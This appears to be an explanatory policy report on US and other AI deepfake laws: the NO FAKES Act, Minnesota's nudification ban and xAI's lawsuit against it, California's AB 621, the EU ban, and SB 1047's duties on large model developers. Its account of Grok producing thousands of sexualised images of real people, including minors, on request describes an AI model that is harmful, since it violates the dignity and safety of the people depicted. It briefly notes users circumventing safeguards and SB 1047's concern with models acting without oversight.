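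The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in the version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, defines a "digital replica" as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The replica must show a performance the person never gave or change the fundamental character of a real one. Labelling it as AI-generated is not a defence.

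People could not sell this right during their lifetime, but they could license it for up to ten years at a time. After death it would pass to their heirs for ten years, and the heirs could renew it for up to 70 years in total if they kept using the voice or likeness in public.

A person or company could violate the right either by making a replica public without permission or by offering a product built to make unauthorised replicas. Making a replica and keeping it private would not be a violation. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" replicas, but only the 2023 draft and the 2024 version covered production. News reports, documentaries, satire and parody would be exempt within limits, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

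The defendant must have known that the replica was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided finding out. For most platforms, only a formal notice or a court order counts as knowledge. The person imitated could sue, and so could a record company with an exclusive contract for that person's recordings.

### Which tools the bill covers

A product or service breaks the rule if it meets any one of three tests:

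- Design: its maker primarily designed it to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission.
- Other uses: it has only limited commercial value apart from producing such replicas.
- Marketing: its maker promotes it for producing them, or knowingly works with someone who does.

If a product meets none of the tests, the bill shields its maker from liability for replicas that users publish, even if the maker knows what its users are doing.

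| Product | Design | Other uses | Marketing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning app sold for imitating named singers | Built for it | Few | Promoted for it | Liable |
| General image generator | Built for pictures of anything | Many | Not promoted for it | Shielded |
| General chatbot with a voice mode | Built for conversation | Many | Not promoted for it | Shielded |

If the voice-cloning app offered 500 famous singers' voices by name without licences, the company would owe each singer $25,000, or the singer's losses plus the company's profits from that voice if that total were higher. If all 500 sued, it would owe at least $12.5 million, regardless of how many songs users had made. A company that withdrew its product as soon as it learned the facts would apparently owe nothing, but one that listed singers by name in its menu would struggle to claim it hadn't known.

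The company might have a stronger defense if it deleted the names and let customers clone any voice from a recording they upload. It could then argue that it hadn't designed the app to imitate any specifically identified person, because the customer chooses whom to imitate. A singer's lawyer could answer that the recording identifies the singer. The bill doesn't settle this question, which also arises for nudification apps because they work on whatever photo the user supplies.

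Under this bill, Hanks couldn't sue the image generator's company for supplying the tool, even if he showed it a thousand fakes of him that its customers had published. He could sue if the company had advertised the generator as a way to put him in a commercial without his permission.

The add-on files for image models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai, however, fit the design test almost perfectly, since most of them let a model reproduce one person's face. An individual who uploaded one would owe $5,000. One account had already uploaded 975. Someone who uploaded that many after the bill became law could owe nearly $4.9 million if each file imitated a different person. The developer of the underlying image model would owe nothing.

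The chatbot's maker risks liability only if one of its own voices sounds like a real person. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson said it sounded very much like her. OpenAI said a different actress had recorded it. The bill excuses some coincidental resemblances, but not a resemblance to a famous person whose voice has commercial value. OpenAI could still have invoked the liability shield for tools, or the exemption for companies that remove a replica promptly once they know about it.

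### How the wording changed

The sponsors' first draft, circulated in October 2023, would have let people sue whoever made a replica and any platform that knowingly hosted it. *Senators Officially Introduce NO FAKES Act with Digital Replica Right*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, explains that the sponsors added safe harbours for platforms and tools to the next version after discussions about the difficulties the draft would cause internet companies.

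That version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024), shielded tool-makers only from secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's violation. Producing a replica was itself a violation, so an AI company whose servers generated a fake Tom Hanks might have faced a claim for producing it, although Hanks would have had to prove that the company knew. The tests for tools were also broader. They covered products for making unauthorised replicas of anyone, so the voice-cloning app would have gained little by deleting the singers' names.

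The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) dropped liability for production, extended the shield to direct liability, and added the words "specifically identified individual". But it also made offering a tool built for imitation a violation in its own right, whereas the 2024 bill had only denied such a tool the shield. The 2025 version was therefore worse for makers of purpose-built tools and better for makers of general ones.

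OpenAI and IBM endorsed the bill before these changes. The sponsors' press release for the 2024 version already quoted both companies, according to the intellectual property blog IP Update. YouTube seems to have joined later, around the time of the 2025 version. The narrower tests therefore can't explain OpenAI's and IBM's original support, though the shield that the sponsors added in 2024 might. The public record doesn't show who asked for either change. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the lead sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, called the bill a "real compromise" after long conversations with stakeholders.

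The sponsors also narrowed states' power to regulate tools. The 2024 bill would have let states pass new laws against software that can produce replicas. The 2026 bill would override such laws unless they existed on January 2, 2025, or cover sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The exception for sexually explicit replicas would probably preserve at least part of Minnesota's stricter rule for nudification tools.

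The NO FAKES Act would not override Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security), which is old enough to be exempt. The ELVIS Act served as a model for the federal bill. It also covers technology whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, so general tools probably escape liability in Tennessee too. The Nashville Songwriters Association International praised the federal bill for copying the ELVIS Act and making its legal tools available nationwide. The technology trade group NetChoice complained that the bill leaves state laws like Tennessee's in place.

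### What platforms would have to do

A platform that receives a valid notice would have to remove the replica as soon as "technologically and practically feasible", rather than within a fixed period such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48 hours. Sites that mainly host user uploads would also have to remove later uploads whose digital fingerprint matches that of the reported file. Other services, such as app stores and cloud storage companies, could opt in to the system by registering a contact with the Copyright Office.

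This duty is narrower than the Cato Institute (2026) describes. Cato says platforms would have to run broad filters that remove all current and future content containing the replica. Under the bill's text, the match must be "effectively certain", and the duty covers only copies that users upload after the platform has processed the notice. Someone who re-edited the video could probably post it again until the victim sent another notice.

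A platform that did all this would not be liable. Otherwise, what it owed would depend on how hard it had tried:

- A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules but still broke them would owe $25,000 per work.
- A platform that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work.

It takes only 150 displays to reach the higher limit, so almost any popular video would. The victim could instead claim actual losses and the platform's profits, if those were larger. The Cato Institute cites a warning from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, another trade group, that one service could owe more than $1 billion. That would take 1,334 works at the highest rate or more than 40,000 at the lower rate, and the platform would have to mishandle a notice about each one. This seems unlikely for a company with a working removal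 system but possible for one that ignored all notices.

This bill would burden platforms more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, for two reasons. Victims and record companies could sue without waiting for the FTC to act, and a record company might have thousands of claims. Its text also classifies it as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not shield platforms from claims under it.

### The free-speech objections

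The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *NO FAKES Act* (2024) that news, commentary and art often use real people's images in ways that need neither payment nor permission. NetChoice's Amy Bos warned that the bill gives platforms a financial reason to "aggressively over-remove lawful content". Critics made essentially the same complaint about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it is stronger here because platforms would have to make harder judgements. A moderator would have to decide whether a fake video of a senator is satire, and a wrong decision could cost the platform $25,000.

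Under the bill, a platform that reasonably believed that material was not a replica would owe only actual damages. This protection covers only mistakes about whether the material is a realistic imitation. A platform that recognised an imitation but wrongly thought it was satire would not get this protection, so removing the material would still be the safest choice.

The sponsors made several changes in response. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) calls the new counter-notice procedure the most significant. It lets people dispute the removal of their posts, and the platform can restore a post after 14 days unless the complainant sues. The sponsors also raised the minimum penalty for a false notice from $5,000 to $25,000. A sender who hasn't considered in good faith whether the post is exempt, for example as satire, counts as having lied. The new version exempts libraries,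 archives and non-commercial educational work.

The counter-notice will probably be hard to use. The poster must sign it by hand in front of a notary, which is stricter than the rule in copyright law, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The poster must also give the complainant their name and address and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform may still decide not to restore the post, and even if it does, a joke about that week's news would be out of date after 14 days. The bill also lets a complainant get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous poster, without first convincing a judge that the complaint has merit.

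The committee also answered, at least in part, an objection from Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, which wanted a major overhaul of the bill but didn't oppose it. S&P Global (2026) quotes Rose warning that people could lose the rights to their own likeness in bankruptcy or debt collection. The committee's text now rules out such involuntary transfers. Rose also worried that a company buying a photo app could acquire the app's rights to its users' likenesses. The bill doesn't forbid this, though its requirement that a licence describe its intended uses may limit it.

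### The vote and what came after

On June 18, 2026, the committee approved the bill by voice vote without objection. Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla wanted the duties better tailored to companies of different sizes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had signed a coalition letter opposing the bill as written.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since June 24, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, urged Congress in a New York Times opinion piece to act by the end of the year. If it doesn't, the bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not hurt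 the bill's chances, since Coons is a Democrat and the co-sponsors are seven Democrats and eight Republicans.

### Why YouTube and TikTok backed it

Most of the endorsers that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) are from the entertainment industry, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the major record companies and Disney. The technology companies on the list include OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was "all in", according to the office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

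OpenAI's support is easy to explain because the liability shield would mostly cover its general-purpose products. YouTube and TikTok would have real duties, and their own trade group, NetChoice, opposed the bill.

The safe harbour is less of a reward for platforms' support than it seems, because it mainly protects them from liability that the bill itself would create. It also doesn't clearly protect them from lawsuits under the older state laws that the bill leaves in place.

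Preemption would have some value to platforms because it would stop states from adding most new kinds of claim over replicas in songs, videos and other expressive works. TikTok praised the bill for providing "a clear, federal standard". NetChoice argued that it does not provide one, and the bill's text supports that argument, because Tennessee's law and others like it would continue to apply. The value of preemption to a platform depends on how many new state laws the platform expected.

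Losing Section 230 protection may also matter less than it seems. Federal appeals courts already disagree about whether Section 230 blocks state-law suits over the use of a person's likeness, and in 2021 one of them let a news anchor's claim against Facebook go ahead.

Other motives probably mattered more. YouTube already matches uploads against copyright owners' files through its Content ID system, so fingerprint matching should cost it less than it would cost a smaller rival. Both companies also need music. Universal Music pulled its songs from TikTok for about three months in 2024, in a dispute partly about AI. Backing a bill that record companies badly wanted may have helped repair relations. Neither company has given these reasons publicly.

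Meta, Microsoft, Snap and X all endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but none of them is listed as a supporter of NO FAKES. That fits the claim that companies' support depends on the burden a bill puts on them, because NO FAKES exposes platforms to private lawsuits and much larger payouts. But few companies want to be seen opposing victims of sexual abuse, while staying silent on a bill about singers' voices does little harm to their reputations. NO FAKES also raises harder questions about lawful speech, so a company that cared only about free expression might have made the same choice.

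## Minnesota's nudification law: a deepfake law that binds the tool-maker

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires almost nothing of a company that only makes image software, and the NO FAKES Act would shield the makers of general tools even if they knew what their customers were doing. Minnesota's HF 1606, which the governor signed on May 7, 2026, deals with the same fake nudes as the TAKE IT DOWN Act but makes the company behind the software liable, so it is a fairly good test of whether companies respond to the type of harm or to who is liable for it.

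### The Grok images

In early January 2026, X users replied to photos of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. The other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

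Oh's count left out anything that users made privately, and many sexually suggestive pictures aren't nudes. *Protect Victims*, testimony to Minnesota legislators from the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, cites a study with a higher estimate of 3 million realistic sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, in 11 days, or about 11,400 images an hour. Different days and definitions probably explain much of the gap. On either count, one general-purpose tool was making far more of these images than the specialist sites.

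Existing laws applied more easily to the people who shared the images than to the company whose software made them. Minnesota law and the federal Act already punished people for sharing fake nudes, but not for making them. To charge xAI under the federal Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself had knowingly published the images, even though users had requested them and software had posted them. Victims often couldn't pursue the users either, since RAINN reports that more than half don't know who targeted them.

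Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI rather than its users in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had made sexual images of her at users' request, including one from a photo taken when she was 14. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, she argues that Grok is an unsafe product and that xAI is responsible for it, as a carmaker would be for faulty brakes. xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring their disputes.

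Others have followed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists a class action by five children in California, two cases in Arkansas over images of girls under 15, and a suit by a British member of parliament. It also says that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. So a tool-maker can face serious legal risk without any new statute. But these plaintiffs must first persuade a court that older rules, such as those on defective products, apply to an image generator, which they would not have to do under HF 1606.

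### What the law bans

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* binds anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not allow a user to access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote a service that does this. The law does not exempt small companies.

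To "nudify" means to alter or generate an image or video so that:

1. it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show; and
2. it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

Under HF 1606, intimate parts are the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A realistic bikini picture made from a photo of a woman in jeans would probably qualify, because it shows her inner thighs. The law therefore seems to cover many of the Grok images that may not have been explicit enough for the federal Act. It's less clear whether it applies when a user types a celebrity's name without uploading a photo, because the definition refers to an original image.

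The law exempts services that require the user's own "technical skill", which means a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement to shape the result. The maker of a photo editor would not be liable if someone used it to paint a fake nude by hand. If the editor could also generate one from a typed request, its maker would probably lose the exemption for that feature.

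The law imposes strict liability, so the state can win a case without showing that the company knew about the image or was careless. It's no defence that the person in the picture agreed, or that nobody else saw it. The table applies the federal crime and HF 1606 to realistic fake nudes of adults.

| What happens | Who commits the federal crime | Who violates HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| A man uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself | Nobody | The app's owner |
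| He posts it to humiliate her | The man | The app's owner, because the app made it |
| A woman uses the app to undress a photo of herself | Nobody | The app's owner |
| Someone paints a fake nude by hand in a photo editor and posts it to humiliate the person shown | The person who posted it | Nobody |

The law's effect on companies that only publish a model for download is uncertain. Stability AI owns Stable Diffusion and lets people download it, which seems to bring the company within the ban. But the company doesn't control what happens on a user's own computer, and the user may need some skill to get a realistic result. A court would have to decide whether installing a model and choosing add-on files for it counts as skill in shaping the output.

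An ordinary hosting platform faces less legal risk, because HF 1606 does not require it to remove images and does not change Section 230's protections.

### What it could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". The person shown in an image can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

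The penalties grow quickly because the law counts each use separately. Three women who testified for the bill had discovered that a man they knew had made sexual images of more than 80 women, including them. If he had used one app to make one image of each of 80 women after the law took effect, the app's owner could have owed the state up to $40 million.

Oh counted 6,700 images an hour on X. If only one in a thousand met the law's definition, there would be 6.7 violations an hour, with a maximum penalty of $3.35 million. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 6.7 violations would cost a platform at most about $356,000, and only if it had ignored a valid notice about every image.

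The $3.35 million is a ceiling, and any real penalty would probably be far lower:

- A court can award much less than $500,000 for a violation, and the U.S. Constitution forbids excessive fines.
- Oh counted images requested by users around the world, and Minnesota could presumably penalise only those with some connection to the state.
- The state would have to prove each violation, including that the person was identifiable and the image realistic.
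- Oh's count dates from January, and xAI says that its image tool, Grok Imagine, now has strong protections against making such images.

One in a thousand is only an illustration, though. The share that met the definition could have been much higher, because many of the pictures showed women in bikinis.

A March draft of the bill set the penalty at *at least* $500,000 for each use, which would have made the $3.35 million a minimum (Pampuch, 2026, *Bill Summary H.F. 1606*). Legislators changed the minimum to a maximum before they passed the bill.

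The state may also collect mostly from companies that didn't set out to make nudes and for which nudification is a small part of the business. An anonymous operator of a nudification app abroad would be hard to find and harder to collect from, whereas xAI has American offices, a well-known product and a rich parent company.

### How the bill passed

The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

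The three women told a House committee in February how the images had affected them. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she learned that her husband's best friend of 20 years had made the images. She stopped going to work because she didn't know where they were. Jessica Guistolise said the man had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the other women.

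Their case for binding the tool-maker was partly practical. Kelly pointed out that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a fake nude of her before the next lesson. RAINN's Sandi Johnson argued that Minnesota should go after the websites that profit from the images, just as it had targeted the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. She said that "nudify" apps had 24 million users in one month and that 16 websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. RAINN added that fewer than half of the apps in one study asked whether the person in the photo had consented.

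The ACLU of Minnesota, a free-speech group, also backed the bill (*HF 1606*, 2026). In a letter published by the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026), the group praised the bill for using civil penalties against software owners "while not criminalizing individuals for what could be considered free speech". This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Congress, where civil liberties groups attacked the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and technology companies endorsed it.

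No technology company or trade group appears to have publicly opposed HF 1606 before it passed, though trade groups opposed other bills in the state that spring. In March, TechNet (2026) wrote to the committee that had heard HF 1606 to oppose HF 4138, a bill about protecting children online. In April, NetChoice (2026) testified against a chatbot bill, partly because it imposed strict liability.

HF 1606 also imposed strict liability, so NetChoice's general objection should have applied to it. The most likely explanation for the silence is that few lobbyists would want to speak after Kelly and defend the software. But some companies may have expected the law to apply to specialist apps, or thought that their own models refused such requests reliably enough. The change to the minimum penalty is consistent with quiet lobbying, but legislators could have made it unprompted.

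### Why xAI sued

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law was due to take effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment and asked a federal court to suspend it.

xAI had an obvious defence of its own conduct, since its rules already forbid users to nudify real people. The company said it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that these efforts had led to 244 arrests. It has also begun suing users who it says got around its safeguards.

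None of this would protect xAI under HF 1606, because the company would be liable for any nudified image Grok still produced. Suppose Minnesotans asked Grok to undress someone a million times in a year and it refused 99.9% of the requests. The other 1,000 could cost xAI up to $500 million. Under a takedown law, a platform avoids liability by responding to every valid notice.

xAI chose to drop part of the activity, as the economics of strict liability would predict. It told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the tool had changed in the state by early September.

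xAI and Minnesota draw different conclusions from this. xAI argues that strict liability discourages companies from offering lawful tools. Minnesota argues that, since xAI has admitted it can switch off the relevant editing feature, compliance costs very little. The cost depends heavily on how precisely xAI can switch the feature off. Blocking every edit to a photo of a real person would be easy, but it would also stop people from restoring old family pictures. Blocking only realistic edits that reveal more of someone's body is much harder to do without mistakes.

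### The free-speech argument

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. Its complaint is that HF 1606 goes much further. Fortune (2026) reports its objection that the definition of an intimate part includes body parts that people routinely show in public. The law has no exceptions for art, journalism, medicine or politics, and it applies even when an adult wants an altered picture of herself. xAI also argues that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and its own law on sharing fake nudes.

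Minnesota's main defense is that the law regulates a tool, and that offering a tool isn't speech. It compares Grok's undressing feature to a lock pick, which the state can restrict without restricting the books behind the door. If a court agrees, it will probably apply a fairly lenient test, under which Minnesota must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If the court decides that the law targets speech for its content, the state must show that nothing less restrictive would work as well, and laws rarely pass that test.

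The lock-pick comparison has a weakness, because whether Grok breaks the law depends on what its picture shows. Adding a coat to a photo of a politician is legal, but removing his shirt may not be. That looks like regulation of content. Minnesota replies that it's concerned with harm to the person depicted, not any message in the picture, and that courts have upheld restrictions on strip clubs for similar reasons. That answer is more convincing for fake nudes than for pictures of shirtless politicians.

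Minnesota also says the law doesn't cover parody, because nobody would mistake a parody for a real picture. But the definition is about the body part, which can look real even in an absurd picture. Suppose Grok produces a realistic picture of a senator in swimming trunks, boxing a kangaroo. No reasonable person would believe the fight took place, but they might well believe the chest was his. Minnesota argues that the satirist could legally make the picture by hand in Photoshop instead, but that would exclude people who can't use Photoshop.

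As for consenting adults, the state answers that someone who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This is a good reason to think the ban does them little harm, but it doesn't explain why they should need the state's permission to use the software.

Minnesota's strongest argument for targeting the tool is that other laws act too late. The attorney general's brief compares laws against sharing to putting out buckets during a flood instead of stopping the leak. A takedown law works only if a victim finds the image, and a criminal law works only if the police find the person who made it. Minnesota also argues that the harm begins when someone makes the image, even if they never share it. Kelly's fears about where her pictures had gone partly support this, although she was also afraid that people would see them.

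The law's weakest point seems to be that it has no knowledge requirement. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they hadn't read. The court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books too. An image company facing $500,000 a picture might similarly refuse any request close to what the law prohibits. Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer who writes about online speech, told MPR News (2026) that a company could be liable even if it had tried to prevent the misuse.

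Minnesota replies that xAI clearly knows what its users do, since it can count the accounts it has suspended. That's a fair criticism of xAI, but HF 1606 applies equally to companies with much better records. The comparison with booksellers isn't perfect either, because a bookseller passes on what someone else wrote, whereas Grok makes the picture itself and xAI can screen each one before the user sees it. Kosseff says it remains unclear whether the free-speech rights belong to the company, the person typing the request or the person who sees the result.

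xAI also has a high bar to clear, because it challenged the whole law before the state had used it against anyone. It must show that the law's unconstitutional effects are large compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota points out that xAI gave figures for unlawful images but none for the lawful ones it says the law would stop.

### In court

Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 to suspend the law, and it took effect the next day. He refused again on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that he gave weight to xAI's delay of almost three months after the governor signed the law. He wrote that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state.

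Frank didn't rule on whether the law was valid. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said the court would examine them fully later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI appealed.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law while it considers the appeal. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that xAI had disputed the finding that it waited too long. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win, or may only have wanted to keep things as they were during the appeal.

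The law was therefore in force for about two months. The order may not stop victims from suing over images made during that time, because xAI sued only the attorney general. But a ruling that the law is unconstitutional would probably end their cases too.

Kosseff (2026) wrote about the appeal's wider importance in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* in early November, while the appeal was still under way. The case may settle what a company must know before a state can hold it liable for what its AI makes. If the Eighth Circuit requires some knowledge or carelessness, legislators could add that requirement to HF 1606 and keep the rest. If it decides that an image generator is protected speech and that the ban is too broad, laws aimed at tools would be much harder to defend.

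### X's other Minnesota lawsuit

xAI's suit was the second that one of Musk's companies had brought over a Minnesota deepfake law. In April 2025, X sued over a 2023 law against using deepfakes to influence elections. This law was much less of a threat to X than HF 1606 was to xAI. It targeted people who spread deepfakes, and it made liability depend on their state of mind.

Minnesota's election deepfake law originally applied to people who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the item was a deepfake, according to the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). By the time X sued, the law required knowledge or reckless disregard, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*. The penalties included jail.

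X argued that the law would make platforms criminally liable for decisions about harmless political speech, including humour, and that Section 230 overrode the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said he was "almost positive" the courts would strike it down, because the First Amendment protects even political lies.

A federal court dismissed X's challenge for lack of standing, without deciding whether the law was valid. X hadn't shown that the law put it at real risk, because it hadn't shown that it would act with the state of mind that a violation requires. A content creator and a Republican state legislator challenged the same law in a separate case, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit declined to suspend it for them.

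X's defeat fits poorly with the claim that companies oppose laws according to how much the laws burden them. The court dismissed the suit because, in effect, the law might never apply to X. X sued anyway, and said it was the only platform to do so, though other platforms faced the same law.

A belief in free speech or Musk's politics would explain this. Erin Maye Quade, the state senator who wrote the election law, accused him of wanting to spread deepfakes of candidates himself. X may also have worried about the cost of moderating political posts that users reported, since a platform that ignores enough reports might look reckless. But that cost would have been small next to $500,000 per image.

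X endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, while xAI sued over HF 1606. Both laws deal with fake nudes, and Musk controls both companies, so the clearest difference is who bears the burden. Free speech could also explain the different responses, because HF 1606 has no exception for consent or matters of public concern, while the federal Act's criminal provision does. But the Act's removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern either, and X accepted it. Free-speech principle probably explains the election lawsuit better than cost does. In the nudification lawsuit, both principle and a potentially very large cost give xAI reason to sue.

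The two Minnesota cases also show that a strict law is easier to challenge. The election law's demanding standard of fault protected X from prosecution, which made it harder for X to challenge the law. HF 1606 has no such standard, so xAI could more easily show that it was at risk.

### Laws in between

A state can regulate the companies behind nudification tools without making them liable for every image. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* notes that Texas and California passed laws aimed at operators before Minnesota went further.

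California's AB 621, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, extends liability to companies that help deepfake pornography sites operate, such as web hosts and payment processors. A victim can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly helps such a site, and can recover up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice. If a prosecutor or victim sends the company evidence about a customer and it's still serving that customer 30 days later, the law presumes it's at fault.

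This resembles notice and takedown, except that the company must drop a whole customer instead of removing one picture. It requires little of a payment processor that already avoids these sites. Cutting off a site's suppliers can work, as it did with Mr.DeepFakes, but AB 621 would do less about Grok, since few suppliers would drop xAI over one feature.

The European Union chose a standard closer to reasonable care. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on nudification systems to the EU's AI Act. The ban covers systems offered for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, as well as general systems whose makers haven't taken reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. Britain's government announced in January 2026 that it would criminalise supplying tools designed for nudification, an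 offence that probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot like Grok.

xAI's objections to HF 1606 suggest how a general AI company might view these laws. xAI complained most specifically that Minnesota would punish companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. AB 621 wouldn't do that, because a company that acts on its notices is fairly safe. The EU ban wouldn't either, provided that the company's safeguards were reasonable, and it covers only images made without consent.

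The EU's maximum fine for a banned AI practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that could exceed anything Minnesota would realistically collect. But a company that took reasonable precautions could avoid the EU fine even if a few images got through, whereas each of those images would violate Minnesota's law.

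## California's SB 1047: a duty of care on model developers

Minnesota wrote HF 1606 to make the company behind an image tool pay for each nudified picture. In August 2024, almost two years earlier, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and a later release gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but it had come close enough to becoming law that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all put their views in writing.

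### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. A start-up that trained its own model for $20 million would have had no duties under the bill.

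Developers of covered models had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and
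- other grave harms to public safety that are comparably severe.

Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, or if the developer's creation or release of the model hadn't caused or "materially enabled" it. A guide from the bill's supporters, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer.

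### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. Most of the work would have gone into a written safety and security protocol describing how the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

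Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its controls, or the model acting on its own without a user's request.

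The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make bioweapons would have struggled to defend itself if all its main rivals had.

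### Copies that other people change

Suppose a developer publishes a covered model for download, and a stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning it (training it further) on virology papers. The stranger would have had no duties under the bill. The original developer's duty of care extended to "covered model derivatives", and its protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. If someone then used the altered copy to make a weapon, the state could have argued that the developer should have foreseen this.

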